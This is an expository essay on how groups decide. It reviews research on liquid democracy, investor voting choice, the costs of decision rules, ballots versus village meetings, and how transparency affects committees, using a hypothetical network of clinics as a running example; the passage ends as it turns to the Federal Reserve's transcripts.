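The theorem shows that a bad network exists for every local rule, but not how common such networks are. There is some evidence that votes concentrate in practice. *Der Spiegel* reported that a linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party received so many delegations that his "vote was like a decree". Kahng and colleagues also cite research finding that the party's most powerful delegates voted reasonably and did not abuse their position. But honest delegates can still be mistaken, so good conduct does not solve the accuracy problem.

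A central authority can solve this problem by capping the number of votes that any delegate receives. But the cap in the proof is very strict. According to Berinsky and colleagues, it must grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters, which is less than four for a million people.

### Conditions under which delegation is safe

Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, reach a more favourable conclusion by dropping the fixed network and treating delegation as partly random. Everyone has some chance of delegating to anyone else, and that chance may depend on how competent both people are. They prove that any loss compared with direct voting disappears in large groups if two conditions hold:

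- The largest number of votes that anyone holds grows more slowly than the population.
- Delegation raises the average competence behind each vote by at least a fixed amount.

The first condition limits the role of luck. A delegate who holds w votes adds w² times as much variance to the count as an equally competent voter with one vote. A delegate with 100 votes therefore adds as much variance as 10,000 voters with one vote each, which is 100 times as much as the 100 people would have added by voting separately. The second condition ensures that delegation raises competence enough to make up for concentrating votes. If it raises average competence from clearly below one half to clearly above it, a large group that would almost certainly have been wrong will almost certainly be right.

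Three patterns of behaviour meet both conditions. In the first, people delegate with a fixed probability, always to someone more competent. In the second, people choose their delegates at random, but less competent people are more likely to delegate, which helps even though nobody can tell who is competent. In the third, people delegate with a fixed probability and are somewhat more likely to choose a competent delegate. Under the second and third patterns, the largest number of votes held by any one delegate grows only logarithmically with the population.

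These guarantees apply to large groups whose members make independent errors and whose votes spread among many delegates. A network with one famous expert may resemble Kahng and colleagues' star more than any of these patterns. Neither set of results establishes how much delegation a group can tolerate. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) addresses this by defining a stricter test of whether a rule can still beat direct voting when at least a given share of voters delegate.

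### A theorem in favour of a little delegation

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies people who deliberately choose whether to vote or delegate and who all want the group to be right. Each group contains one or more known experts of equal competence and at least two other members. The other members' competence lies between 50% and the experts' level, and each of them knows their own competence but not anyone else's. A delegated vote goes to an expert picked at random.

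They proved that any such group, of any finite size, has an equilibrium with some delegation in which the group is strictly more likely to be right than if everyone votes. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no one can gain by changing only their own strategy. The proof has three steps.

1. Someone who is barely better than a coin toss adds almost nothing by voting and does more good by giving the vote to an expert. Universal voting is therefore not an equilibrium once people can delegate.
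2. Because everyone wants the same result, the strategies that make the group right most often must form an equilibrium. If they did not, someone could improve the group's chances by changing their own strategy.
3. Universal voting is one of the available sets of strategies, but it is not an equilibrium. The best set must therefore do strictly better.

Allowing abstention offers no such guarantee, because universal voting can still be an equilibrium. Delegation beats every equilibrium with abstention in some groups but does worse than abstention in others.

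In every equilibrium of this kind, experts vote, and only people below some level of competence delegate or abstain. The next table gives the predictions when experts are right 70% of the time and non-experts' competence is spread evenly between 50% and 70%.

| | Five people, one expert | Fifteen people, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% right | 83.2% right |
| Best equilibrium with delegation | 73.1% right; 22% of non-experts delegate | 84.3% right; 16% delegate |
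| Best equilibrium with abstention | 72.4% right; 40% of non-experts abstain | 84.9% right; 40% abstain |

The possible gains are small unless experts are far better than everyone else. If the expert in a group of five is right 90% of the time and nobody else exceeds 70%, the best use of either option improves on universal voting by 14%.

Letting participants choose can also lead to bad equilibria. In the group of five, if all but one of the non-experts delegate to the expert, the last one's vote cannot change the result, so that person has no reason to keep it. If they all delegate, the group is right only 70% of the time, less often than if everyone voted.

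Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, also find both promise and risk in delegation when some voters are partisans, who support one option whatever the evidence. A well-meaning person might delegate to a partisan by mistake. Even so, the best equilibrium under liquid democracy is at least as good as the best under direct or representative democracy. But liquid democracy also has equilibria that are worse than the best ones under the other two systems, usually because too many people delegate to too few.

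Dhillon and colleagues identify one case in which coordination should be easy. In this case, everyone knows who the partisans are and how well informed each person is, and at least one non-partisan is sufficiently well informed. If voters rule out strategies that can never help them, then do the same with the strategies that remain, they reach the efficient result. Without delegation, the same reasoning does not lead to a single outcome.

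### How people delegate in experiments

Mooers and colleagues tested their theory with 300 participants, mostly students, who took part over Zoom. In each round, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. Each participant received a message naming one of the boxes and learned how likely the message was to be accurate. This probability was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for non-experts. Non-experts could either vote or delegate in one treatment, and either vote or abstain in the other. The groups had five or fifteen members, as in the table above.

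Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as the best equilibrium required, but abstained about as often as they should have. In groups of five, non-experts whose messages were at least 65% accurate still delegated about 37% of the time, while those who could abstain did so 9% of the time. In groups of fifteen, the figures were 27% and 13%.

Delegation produced fewer right decisions than universal voting in three of four comparisons, and abstention did at least as well as universal voting in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant. The rules usually gave the same answer, so few rounds could show which was better. Mooers and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping, which simulates experiments by resampling real data. They repeatedly drew participants, with all of their choices, and placed them in new groups. They simulated the experiment 100,000 times and compared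 the rules only on decisions where the rules gave different results.

A second experiment tested whether the exact percentages had encouraged people to delegate. Mooers and colleagues showed 550 online participants 300 moving dots for one second. Between 3% and 5% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Participants reported which way the dots seemed to be moving, then chose whether to vote. The experts were the 20% of each group who had performed best in recent rounds. Nobody knew exactly how accurate they or the experts were. Participants again delegated far more often than they abstained, and in groups of five they did so more than twice as often.

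The next table shows how often universal voting came out ahead in the simulated repetitions of both experiments.

| Experiment | Group size | Ahead of delegation | Ahead of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots | 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots | 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots | 125 | 95% | 48% |

These percentages measure how consistently universal voting won, not by how much. In the box experiment with groups of five, the two rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. Universal voting was typically right in about 54% of those disagreements and delegation in 46%, so delegation got roughly two fewer decisions right in every hundred. The 70% in the first row averages quite different results from two versions of the experiment, 85% and 55%.

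Participants in the dots experiment overestimated the experts' accuracy. In the easier version, they thought experts were right 71% of the time, but the true figure was 63%. This may have encouraged delegation, but it does not explain why people delegated more than they abstained, since the difference remained after Mooers and colleagues controlled for beliefs.

They suspect that people compare themselves only with the expert. With nobody else involved, delegating to someone more competent would always be right. It becomes a mistake when others are delegating too, and people may overlook this or underestimate the value of many independent opinions. Abstaining draws more attention to the rest of the group because it makes people wonder who will vote instead. The explanation fits the data, but the experiments did not test it directly.

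Mooers and colleagues also considered whether their assumptions were biased against delegation. In three-person examples, they allowed for different preferences, costly information and shared errors among non-experts. None of these changes clearly favoured delegation over abstention. When preferences differ, for example, someone who disagrees with the expert has more influence if members who share the expert's preferences abstain than if they delegate to the expert.

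### Delegating to people one knows

In Mooers and colleagues' experiments, the computer picked the experts and participants did not know one another. Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments with 168 people who already knew one another, in settings such as classrooms and company workshops. (Their paper is the later version of Halpern and colleagues' work.) Each task had eight yes/no questions on a topic, such as identifying landmarks or predicting football results. Before seeing the questions, participants chose whether to answer them or delegate the whole task to a named person in the group. Those who delegated also answered the questions later, so the researchers could compare liquid democracy with direct voting by the same people.

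Participants delegated a little under half the time, but the rate varied from 22% on one task to 80% on another. Less competent people delegated more often, and more competent people were more likely to receive votes. Both tendencies were statistically clear but weak, with correlations of about 0.17 in size. Across all the tasks there were only four delegation cycles, each between two people.

Votes rarely became concentrated. Only about 5% of those who voted directly received five or more delegations, and controlling half the votes typically took about the square root of the number of voters, or about seven people in a group of 50. In one exception, a single participant received more than half the votes.

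These results support Halpern and colleagues' assumptions about behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that delegation improves decisions. Mooers and colleagues note that liquid democracy did not produce a significantly higher share of right answers than universal voting in these experiments, and that there were few observations. Berinsky and colleagues also did not pay participants for right answers.

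The two sets of experiments are compatible. People delegated often in both, but in Berinsky and colleagues' groups they could choose anyone, and they spread their votes widely. The clinics might see the same wide spread if staff chose colleagues they had worked with, and a much worse result if the network published a list of three recommended experts. Delegates could also gain votes because they are already popular. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) models this by assuming that voters who can see the running totals are more likely to choose a popular delegate.

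### Online organisations with real money

The highest-stakes use of liquid democracy is now in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members use blockchains to vote on shared funds and rules. According to Mooers and colleagues, several DAOs control billions of dollars and use liquid democracy to guide their operations. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 DAOs in 2024.

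PolicyEd, an educational site, describes a political science study of liquid democracy on blockchains that covers more than 250,000 voters. It identifies two main difficulties. One is the rise of "superdelegates", a few people with so much voting power that members may not be able to hold them to account by reclaiming their votes. The other is that finding a well-informed delegate can be as hard as making an informed choice between candidates.

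Unlike the laboratory groups, DAOs usually give members votes in proportion to the tokens they own, so one person may hold many votes before anybody delegates. A cap on delegations would not limit that person's power, and the theorems about delegation to experts assume that each person starts with one vote.

### Investors who vote their own shares

Investment funds have moved the other way, from full delegation towards choice. Fund managers traditionally vote the shares they hold for their investors. In 2021 BlackRock began to let some investors vote for themselves, and Vanguard, State Street and others followed. Malenko and Malenko (2025) report in *Voting Choice* that by the third quarter of 2025, investors with more than 20% of BlackRock's eligible assets, over $800 billion, had chosen to vote for themselves. An earlier version (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) gave the share as 25% in September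 2022, when the programme was open only to institutions. It has since expanded to retail investors. Because delegation is the default, the remaining assets may belong to investors who trust BlackRock's judgement or who never considered the question.

The INDEX Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in 2022 and again in 2025, would go further and require passively managed funds to collect voting instructions from all their investors. The 2022 version would have barred a fund with more than 1% of a company's shares from voting without instructions, except on routine matters. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an executive order with a similar aim.

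Malenko and Malenko compare having the manager vote all the shares, having every investor vote, and letting each investor choose whether to vote or delegate. In their model, a proposal has a common value, such as its effect on profits, and a private value that differs between investors, such as its fit with their views on the environment. The manager has some information about the common value, and investors may too.

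If investors want the same thing and information is free, the best system is to let each investor choose whether to vote or delegate. Poorly informed investors delegate, and well-informed ones, such as a pension fund with local knowledge, vote for themselves. A mandate like the INDEX Act would do worse, because it would make uninformed investors vote. This result agrees with Mooers and colleagues' theorem and shares its weakness of assuming that people delegate only as much as they should.

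When preferences differ, investors may delegate too little. An investor with strong views but no information may keep their vote to express those views. This makes the decision less informed, but the investor considers only the harm to their own shares and ignores the harm to everyone else's. If enough investors do this, they may be better off as a group when the manager votes all the shares.

Investors may also delegate too much. Suppose 101 investors own one share each, 30 have delegated to a manager who votes yes, and one is still deciding whether to delegate. That investor's choice matters only if the other 100 votes are split evenly, which means 20 direct voters said yes and 50 said no. If the investor delegates, the proposal passes against the wishes of 50 of the 70 direct voters. In close votes, delegation therefore tends to help the manager's side against a majority of those who vote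 directly.

The effect of growing disagreement depends on whose views become stronger. If moderate investors become more partisan, many of them stop delegating, the vote loses the manager's information, and full delegation can become the best system. If only investors at the extremes become more partisan, moderates keep delegating, and letting investors choose is better than full delegation. If enough investors at the extremes hold very strong views, requiring everyone to vote can be better than either.

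Letting investors choose can also reduce the manager's research, because research costs money and she has less reason to pay for it when she holds fewer votes. As her information gets worse, more investors take back their votes, which reduces her incentive further. Eventually, investors may delegate no votes and the manager may do no research, even when all the investors want the same thing and would be better off if she did the research and voted for them.

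Voting choice also creates a problem when a manager has strong views of her own. When she votes for all her investors, concern for them restrains her. When they can choose, those who disagree with her tend to vote for themselves. The investors who still delegate to her then tend to share her views, so she votes closer to her own preferences. She may still offer the choice, because investors who can vote as they like are less likely to take their money elsewhere.

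## Time, cost and inclusion

An investor who leaves her votes to a fund manager saves the time of studying each proposal, but the manager may vote against her wishes. Groups face a similar trade-off when they choose a decision rule. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), describes it with two curves, one for the time and effort of reaching agreement and one for the harm that decisions do to people who did not agree to them.

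### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being left out

Buchanan and Tullock imagine someone choosing a rule for a group of N people before she knows which decisions will come up or which side she will be on. The rule sets the number of people, K, who must agree before the group can act. She wants the K that gives the lowest sum of two costs:

- External costs are the harm she expects from decisions that others make without her consent. They fall as K rises and reach zero when K equals N, because she can then block anything that would hurt her.
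- Decision costs are the time and effort she expects to spend on reaching agreement. They rise with K, and they rise steeply as K approaches N.

*The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, concludes that someone choosing a voting rule would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. In practice, unanimity is hard to reach because everyone has a veto. If all 101 clinic staff must agree, each of them can hold out for a favour in return. If any 51 are enough, colleagues can turn to someone else. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, therefore distinguishes between needing any 51 members of a larger group and needing every member of a group of 51. A panel that must be unanimous can lose much of the time its small size was meant to save.

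For the clinics, K is 51 in a pooled majority vote, 11 if Clinic 1's staff decide by majority, and 1 if their head of data decides. But the external-cost curve describes rules under which any K people can act for the group, which is more dangerous than letting only K named people do so. If any resident of a town could order street repairs at public expense, each would order too many, because the others would pay most of the bill. A single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less.

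The best K is higher when a decision can do outsiders serious harm. For example, Buchanan and Tullock argue that people may accept long negotiations over changes to property rights in return for something close to a veto. Majority rule has no special place in their theory. Kenneth May's theorem does single it out, but for the different problem of choosing between two options on equal terms.

The theory works less well if people can predict who will lose. Clinics 4 and 5 might accept a quick majority rule if they expected to win about as often as the others, but they would have little reason to if Clinics 1, 2 and 3 always voted together.

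### Time to talk

Much of the work of reaching agreement is listening to other people. If each of the 101 staff speaks for three minutes, the meeting lasts about five hours, while five delegates need 15 minutes. Because everyone present has to listen, the full meeting takes about 510 hours of staff time, compared with an hour and a quarter for the delegates' meeting. If twice as many people attend and speak, a meeting lasts twice as long and takes four times as much staff time.

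If the clinics hold separate meetings at the same time and then each send a delegate to a joint one, everyone can speak and the process takes 78 minutes. It uses about 103 hours of staff time, a fifth of what the full meeting needs, but staff who aren't delegates hear only colleagues from their own clinic.

A ballot that everyone fills in at once takes much less staff time, about eight hours in total at five minutes each. But the clinics lose the discussion, where someone who knows that A loses data during power cuts could tell everyone else.

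A simple example shows how the best size of meeting depends on urgency and on the stakes for outsiders. Suppose K of the staff meet and speak for three minutes each. Everyone left out later loses h hours of work, on average, because the system does not suit them. The old system is failing, so each hour before the decision also costs the network u hours of work. The total cost in hours is

h(101 − K) + 0.05K² + 0.05uK,

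where 0.05 hours is three minutes. This is lowest when K = 10h − u/2, provided that the result lies between 1 and 101.

| Loss to each person left out | Cost of each hour's delay | Best number at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | 10 |
| 5 hours | None | 50 |
| 5 hours | 60 hours of work | 20 |
| 5 hours | 90 hours of work | 5 |
| 10 hours | 60 hours of work | 70 |

The example assumes that attending protects only the person who attends. If the attendees want much the same things as everyone else, as members of a panel drawn by lot usually do, each attendee protects many people and the best number of attendees is far smaller. The example also leaves out bargaining, which would add to the time and effort that large meetings take.

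### Time to count

Counting takes less time than talking because many people can count at once. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged a hierarchy by the number of managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

If a clerk takes one minute to read a number and add it to a running total, one clerk needs 101 minutes to count the clinics' ballots. Several clerks can divide up the ballots and combine their subtotals in pairs, roughly halving the number of subtotals each round.

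| Clerks | Minutes to count 101 ballots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 8 |

With enough clerks, n ballots take 1 + log<sub>2</sub>(n) minutes, rounded up. A thousand times as many ballots add only about ten minutes but require about a thousand times as many clerks. Extra clerks cannot bring the time for 101 ballots below eight minutes, because each round has to wait for the one before. Van Zandt (2001) argues more generally that delay remains even when people share the work.

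*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* describes the task in Radner's model as "associative computation", meaning that the answer is the same however the clerks group the items. Adding up the clinics' margins has this property, so it always gives the pooled result. Passing on only the winners' names can change the result and saves almost no time, so speed is a poor reason for two-stage voting. Discussion is harder to divide up, because a point someone makes in Clinic 3 might have changed minds in Clinic 5.

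### Ballots against village meetings

Two field experiments compared ballots with meetings where a few people had most of the say. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 Indonesian villages applying for infrastructure grants. Each village proposed a general project and a women's project. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by plebiscite, a direct vote in which all adults could vote on the general project and all women could vote on the women's project. In the other 32, representatives of the village's hamlets chose at meetings that local leaders also attended. Hamlets nominated projects in the same way under both methods.

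Voting in a plebiscite took about 10 minutes, while attending a meeting took about three hours. On average, 807 people voted and about 48 attended a meeting, so voters spent about 135 hours in total and the people at one meeting spent about 144. A plebiscite therefore included about 17 times as many people for roughly the same total participant time, not counting the work of organising it.

Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, randomly assigned 250 Afghan villages to use secret-ballot referendums or consultation meetings to select local projects, funded by grants averaging about $30,000 per village. An elected council drew up the list of projects under both methods. The meetings were open to everyone, but the council made the final choice.

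Both experiments found that ballots made villagers more satisfied. In Indonesia, plebiscites raised by 21 percentage points the share of villagers who said the chosen project matched their wishes, and by 13 points the share satisfied with the whole programme. The share who planned to contribute labour, money or food was 17 points higher, but Olken did not follow the villages long enough to see whether they did. In Afghanistan, average satisfaction across four questions was about 0.08 standard deviations higher with ballots. The results are hard to compare because Olken asked mainly about the project, while Beath and colleagues asked about village leaders and household finances.

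In Indonesia, villagers were more satisfied with plebiscites than with meetings, even though the types of general project hardly differed. Roads and bridges made up 59% of general projects in plebiscite villages and 61% in meeting villages. Plebiscites favoured more central and less populous hamlets, but villagers were still more satisfied after Olken controlled for the project's type, its location and how well it fitted their own preferences. For the women's project, satisfaction clearly rose among women, who could vote on it, but not among men, who could not. This suggests that people valued taking part.

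Olken could not fully rule out another explanation, that some lobbyists had promised favours. People in plebiscite villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them, and one village head persuaded the residents of one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to seek a road for them later. However, Olken found no systematic evidence of such deals. Plebiscites made the choice seem much fairer in the poorest villages but made almost no difference in the richest.

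### Who influenced the choice

In Afghanistan, local elites had less influence over which project villages put first when villages used referendums instead of consultation meetings. Under consultation meetings, villages put the male leaders' favourite first 37% of the time and the female leaders' favourite first 25% of the time. Referendums reduced these shares by about 15 and 11 percentage points respectively. The two methods did not differ significantly in which projects villages selected overall.

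Monitors at the meetings saw how the council kept control. About half of the council members gave an opinion, compared with one in eight of the ordinary men present and one in twenty of the ordinary women. In 35% of meetings, the council alone made the choice. Real meetings therefore avoid the five-hour problem partly because most people do not speak.

Referendums weakened elites but did not clearly give ordinary men more influence. Ordinary men's favourite project came first in 33% of villages that held meetings and an estimated seven percentage points less often in villages that held referendums, a difference that could be due to chance. The referendums may have moved the choice towards what ordinary women wanted, but the baseline survey did not cover these women. In the published version, Beath and colleagues (2017) report that referendums also reduced elite influence over where projects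 went. They found no systematic evidence that projects chosen by referendum had a larger impact than those chosen at meetings.

The Indonesian plebiscites had no detectable effect on elite influence over the type of general project. For the women's project, they moved the location to poorer hamlets but also brought the type somewhat closer to what village leaders wanted. Olken suggests that elites had more control over nominations in poor hamlets. Women there may have preferred a second-best project nearby to a better one too far away to use. If so, the final vote gave them more say over the location but could not add a project that nobody had nominated.

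Beath and colleagues offer several reasons why their results differ from Olken's. Their sample was five times as large, so it could reveal smaller effects. Afghan villages usually have a single hamlet, so people argue more about what to build than where to build it. Indonesian villages received funding regularly, which let leaders trade support in one year for a project in a later one. Recent reforms had also made Indonesian leaders more accountable, so there may have been less for a ballot to correct.

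### When the direct method is a meeting

In Swedish local government in the 1920s and 1930s, however, elected councils seem to have done more for the poor than direct democracy did. *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation* (Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom, 2014) uses a population threshold to compare the two systems. From 1919, places with more than 1,500 inhabitants had to elect a council. Smaller places could choose between a council and a town meeting, and most kept the meeting. Places just above and just below the threshold were otherwise similar, so a sudden jump in spending there is good evidence of the system's effect.

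Councils spent 40 to 60% more on public welfare than town meetings did. Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom think this is because local elites could control town meetings more easily. The chairman, often a member of the elite, had great power over the agenda, and many votes were open, which made intimidation easier. Poorer residents also had no party to organise them. The study measures spending and participation, so it does not show which system left residents more satisfied.

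The results from the three countries are more consistent when one compares ballots with meetings rather than direct with representative democracy. The direct method was a ballot in Indonesia and Afghanistan, while in Sweden residents used ballots to elect their council.

| Country | Took part by ballot | Took part in a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 79% of eligible voters | About 2% of all residents |
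| Afghanistan | Just over 60% of adults | About 33% of adults |
| Sweden | More than half of voters in most elections | About 14% of voters, at meetings with a formal vote |

In each country, far more people took part by ballot than by meeting. A town meeting gives everyone the right to speak and vote, but when about one voter in seven attends, those who come act as unelected representatives of the rest.

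Turnout alone does not explain the Swedish result. In about 19% of local elections only one party stood, and those councils spent much less on welfare than councils with several parties. The extra welfare spending under councils went only to people who were organised, mainly the unemployed and their families. Elderly people, widows and disabled people received no more than they did under town meetings. An elected council can therefore also be captured if it faces no competition, and may overlook people whom no party or union represents.

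For the clinics, this evidence favours a ballot over an open meeting that few will attend, particularly if staff need to cooperate with the result. It also gives the other clinics a reason to help write the list of systems, because Clinic 1 would keep much of its influence if they only voted between two products it had already picked.

### When a small group should decide quickly

A small group is the better choice when delay would do more harm than a poor decision, and when others can reverse the decision later. The harm to people who weren't consulted depends on how long the decision lasts, so an expiry date can make it reasonable to consult fewer people.

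Suppose the old records system fails and the network loses 60 hours of work for each hour of delay. With an unsuitable replacement, each person left out of the decision would lose one hour a year for five years. By the earlier formula, the best single meeting has 20 people, and the total loss is 485 hours. If one manager instead chose a system for the first year and a meeting of 40 chose one for the other four, the total would be about 427 hours.

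Without the emergency, the temporary decision would waste time, because a single meeting of 50 would take 380 hours and the best two-step procedure would take 420. Even in the emergency, the saving is only about 35 minutes per person, so a second round of staff training could easily cancel it out. An expiry date helps most when switching is easy, as with a rented system or a temporary rota, and helps little if the first choice ties the network to one vendor.

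An expiry date protects outsiders better than a scheduled review does, because the people who benefit from the decision have to gather support to renew it. After a review, the decision usually stands unless its opponents gather enough support to overturn it. Neither safeguard helps much if the small group can extend its own mandate.

Outsiders can also have a right to object. *The Costs of Decision-Making* describes towns where 20% of the property owners in an area can block an exception to the zoning rules by protesting. The clinics could let Clinic 1 decide unless 21 of the 101 staff object within a week. This takes almost no time when the choice is uncontroversial, but it depends on people hearing about the decision and understanding it within that week.

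Another safeguard is to apply the decision to the deciders too. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people can accept less inclusive rules when decisions apply to everyone alike, because the deciders then have less scope to favour themselves. Clinic 1 should therefore have to use the system it picks and pay the same share per person as everyone else. This safeguard gives little protection if Clinic 1's needs are unusual, since a system that suits specialists may still be slow at a busy reception desk.

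Some questions do not need a network decision. Buchanan and Tullock recommend using the smallest unit that covers the people a decision affects. A majority needs 51 people in a group of 100 but 501 in a group of 1,000, and the larger majority is much harder to assemble. Each clinic can settle its own holiday rota, but a shared records system needs a joint choice because patients move between clinics.

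None of these safeguards can undo permanent harm. If the emergency plan involves deleting old records or giving a vendor access to patients' files, the network should consult more people even when time is short, or choose a slower, reversible plan. It should also separate the power to declare an emergency from the power to act in one. If Clinic 1 has both powers, it can avoid consulting the others whenever it expects them to disagree.

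## What publicity does to the people who decide

An expiry date or a right to object protects the other clinics only if they can find out what Clinic 1 decided. A representative who votes for 20 colleagues owes them an explanation, and they can't sensibly choose whether to send him again if they never learn what he did. But a receptionist who votes on a screen layout acts for herself and owes nobody an explanation, and publishing her vote would mainly help people who wanted to buy it or punish her for it. Direct aggregation therefore usually calls for secret inputs and a public total, while representative aggregation calls for some way of seeing what each representative did.

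John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a vote is a trust, because it affects other people, and that voters should normally cast it in the open. His argument is stronger where only some people can vote and the rest depend on them.

In liquid democracy, the same person can be both a voter and a representative. If a nurse and a receptionist delegate their votes to the head of data, he casts all three votes the same way, so publishing how he cast theirs reveals his own. The network could tell only the nurse and the receptionist, although either of them might pass it on. It could also let people refuse delegations, so that those who accept them knowingly give up their secrecy. But some well-informed people would then refuse, and fewer delegates would hold the votes.

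### Working harder, fitting in and standing out

Economists explain the effects of publicity with models of career concerns, in which people care what others think of their ability. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) traces the main argument for publicity to Bengt Holmström, who showed that people work harder when others can observe their results more precisely, which is called the discipline effect.

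Suppose colleagues judge a new representative by how well her decisions turn out, which depends on her ability, her preparation and luck. If a result is better than they expected, they attribute a share v/(v + n) of the difference to her ability, where v is their uncertainty about her ability, measured as a variance, and n is the variance due to luck and poor observation. If v is 1 and publicity lowers n from 3 to 1, the share rises from 25% to 50%, which doubles her reward for an extra hour of preparation. Colleagues come to expect the extra work, so it does not make her look more able, but she would look less able if she skipped it. Publicity adds less to this reward for a veteran whose ability they already know well. If v is only 1/3, the share rises from 10% to 25%.

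Publicity can also make people hide what they know. Suppose everyone initially believes that system B has a 60% chance of being better than A. Half the representatives are experts who always identify the better system, and the other half are guessers who are right half the time. None of them knows which kind they are. A representative whose research favours A should vote for A, because it now has a two-thirds chance of being better.

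If colleagues see only a representative's vote, choosing A makes him look less able. They expect experts to choose A 40% of the time and guessers 50% of the time, so they would put the chance that he is an expert at 44% after a vote for A and 55% after a vote for B. If he cares mainly about his reputation, he votes for B whatever his research shows. When every representative does this, each is right 60% of the time instead of 75%, and nobody learns who the experts are.

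In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes information about an action from information about its consequences. In the example, colleagues see the voter's action, his vote, but not its consequence, the number of records the system loses. If they later learn which system was better, they put the chance that he is an expert at two thirds after a correct vote and at zero after a wrong one. When his research favours A, he can then expect an average rating of 44% if he votes for A and 22% if he votes for B, so he follows his research. The 2002 version of the paper finds that only information about actions can do this kind of harm, and that the two kinds of information can complement each other. In the example, publishing the vote is harmless once the consequences are public too.

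The problem changes if representatives know how able they are. Guessers then do best for the network by always voting for B, which is right 60% of the time. But if they all did so, only experts would vote for A, and a correct vote for A would prove that the voter was an expert. A guesser would average a rating of 40% by voting for A and 30% by voting for B, so some guessers would gamble on A. In equilibrium they vote for A one time in five, and their accuracy falls to 56%. Publishing the consequences does not prevent this. Hansen and colleagues report a similar result from Gilat Levy's 2007 model of committees, in which transparency leads members who know their own ability to take contrarian positions more often.

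Committees can also conform to a shared position. *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Bauke Visser and Otto Swank in which experts exchange information and then vote. Able experts tend to reach the same conclusion, so open disagreement suggests that someone has misread the evidence. Members who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to present a united front. If some care much more about reputation than others, they may also distort what they tell one another before the vote.

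### Three levels of transparency in a laboratory

Fehrler and Hughes (2015), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested how publicity affects discussion and voting. In their model, a committee of two can change the status quo only if both members vote to do so. Keeping it and changing it are equally likely to be right. An able member knows the right answer, while a less able one has a hint only slightly better than a coin toss. Members say which option their information favours, then how good that information is, and then vote. They care only about how able an outside observer thinks they are.

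The observer sees different things under three sets of rules:

- Under secrecy, the observer sees only the committee's decision.
- Under mild transparency, the observer also sees each member's vote, but not the discussion.
- Under full transparency, the observer sees the votes and the discussion.

Under secrecy, the two members share one reputation, so they should pool their information and follow whoever knows more. Under full transparency, neither wants to admit to having poor information. Changing one's mind also reveals poor information, because an able member never needs to do it. Less able members should therefore stick to their first opinion even when they come to think it is wrong. If the two members disagree, the status quo stays. Under mild transparency, they can share information privately and then vote together, so Fehrler and Hughes predicted the same decisions as under secrecy.

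The experiment involved 132 students in Zurich. In each of 20 rounds, a coin toss selected a blue or a red jar, and groups of one observer and two committee members had to identify it. Choosing red required both votes. Each member had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball of the jar's colour. The others received a ball drawn from the jar, in which 11 of the 20 balls were of that colour. Members told each other a colour, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The observer then estimated the probability that a member was well informed. Members earned more when this estimate was higher, and observers earned more when it was accurate.

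The next table shows how often committees made the wrong decision, with the predictions in brackets.

| | When blue, the status quo, was right | When red, the change, was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 28% (25%) | 26% (25%) | 27% (25%) |
| Mild transparency | 16% (25%) | 46% (25%) | 31% (25%) |
| Full transparency | 16% (11%) | 51% (56%) | 33% (34%) |

Full transparency clearly produced more errors than secrecy when change was right and fewer when the status quo was right. The overall difference of six percentage points is less certain because each rate has a standard error of more than three points.

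Under full transparency, about half of the members who claimed to be well informed were lying, compared with fewer than 1% under secrecy. The claims were still informative, because three quarters would have been false if every member had claimed to be well informed. When a partner claimed to be well informed and named the other colour, less informed members voted against the colour of their own ball about 47% of the time under full transparency and always under secrecy.

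Mild transparency failed for a different reason. About 19% of well-informed members lied about the colour they had seen. Observers judged members by their individual votes and paid little attention to the group's decision, so a well-informed member lost nothing by misleading a partner. Keeping discussion secret did not stop members from lying when they competed for individual credit.

Transparency can still be the better choice if wrongly changing the status quo is much more harmful than wrongly keeping it. Under the predicted error rates, the observer is better off with full transparency if a wrong change is at least 2.2 times as harmful. Under the observed rates, the threshold is about two. A hospital network might meet it if a failed change of records system could endanger patients. But the extra caution comes from members' failure to share information, so the network would also miss many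 changes it should make.

The experiment leaves out two possible benefits of transparency. Members were given their information, so publicity could not make them prepare more. Fehrler and Hughes also acknowledge that the observer in their model gains nothing from learning which members are competent, whereas a clinic could use that knowledge to replace a poor representative.

### The transcripts the Federal Reserve had kept

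Evidence about how publicity affects preparation comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no verbatim record survived. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years and later extended the policy to new ones.

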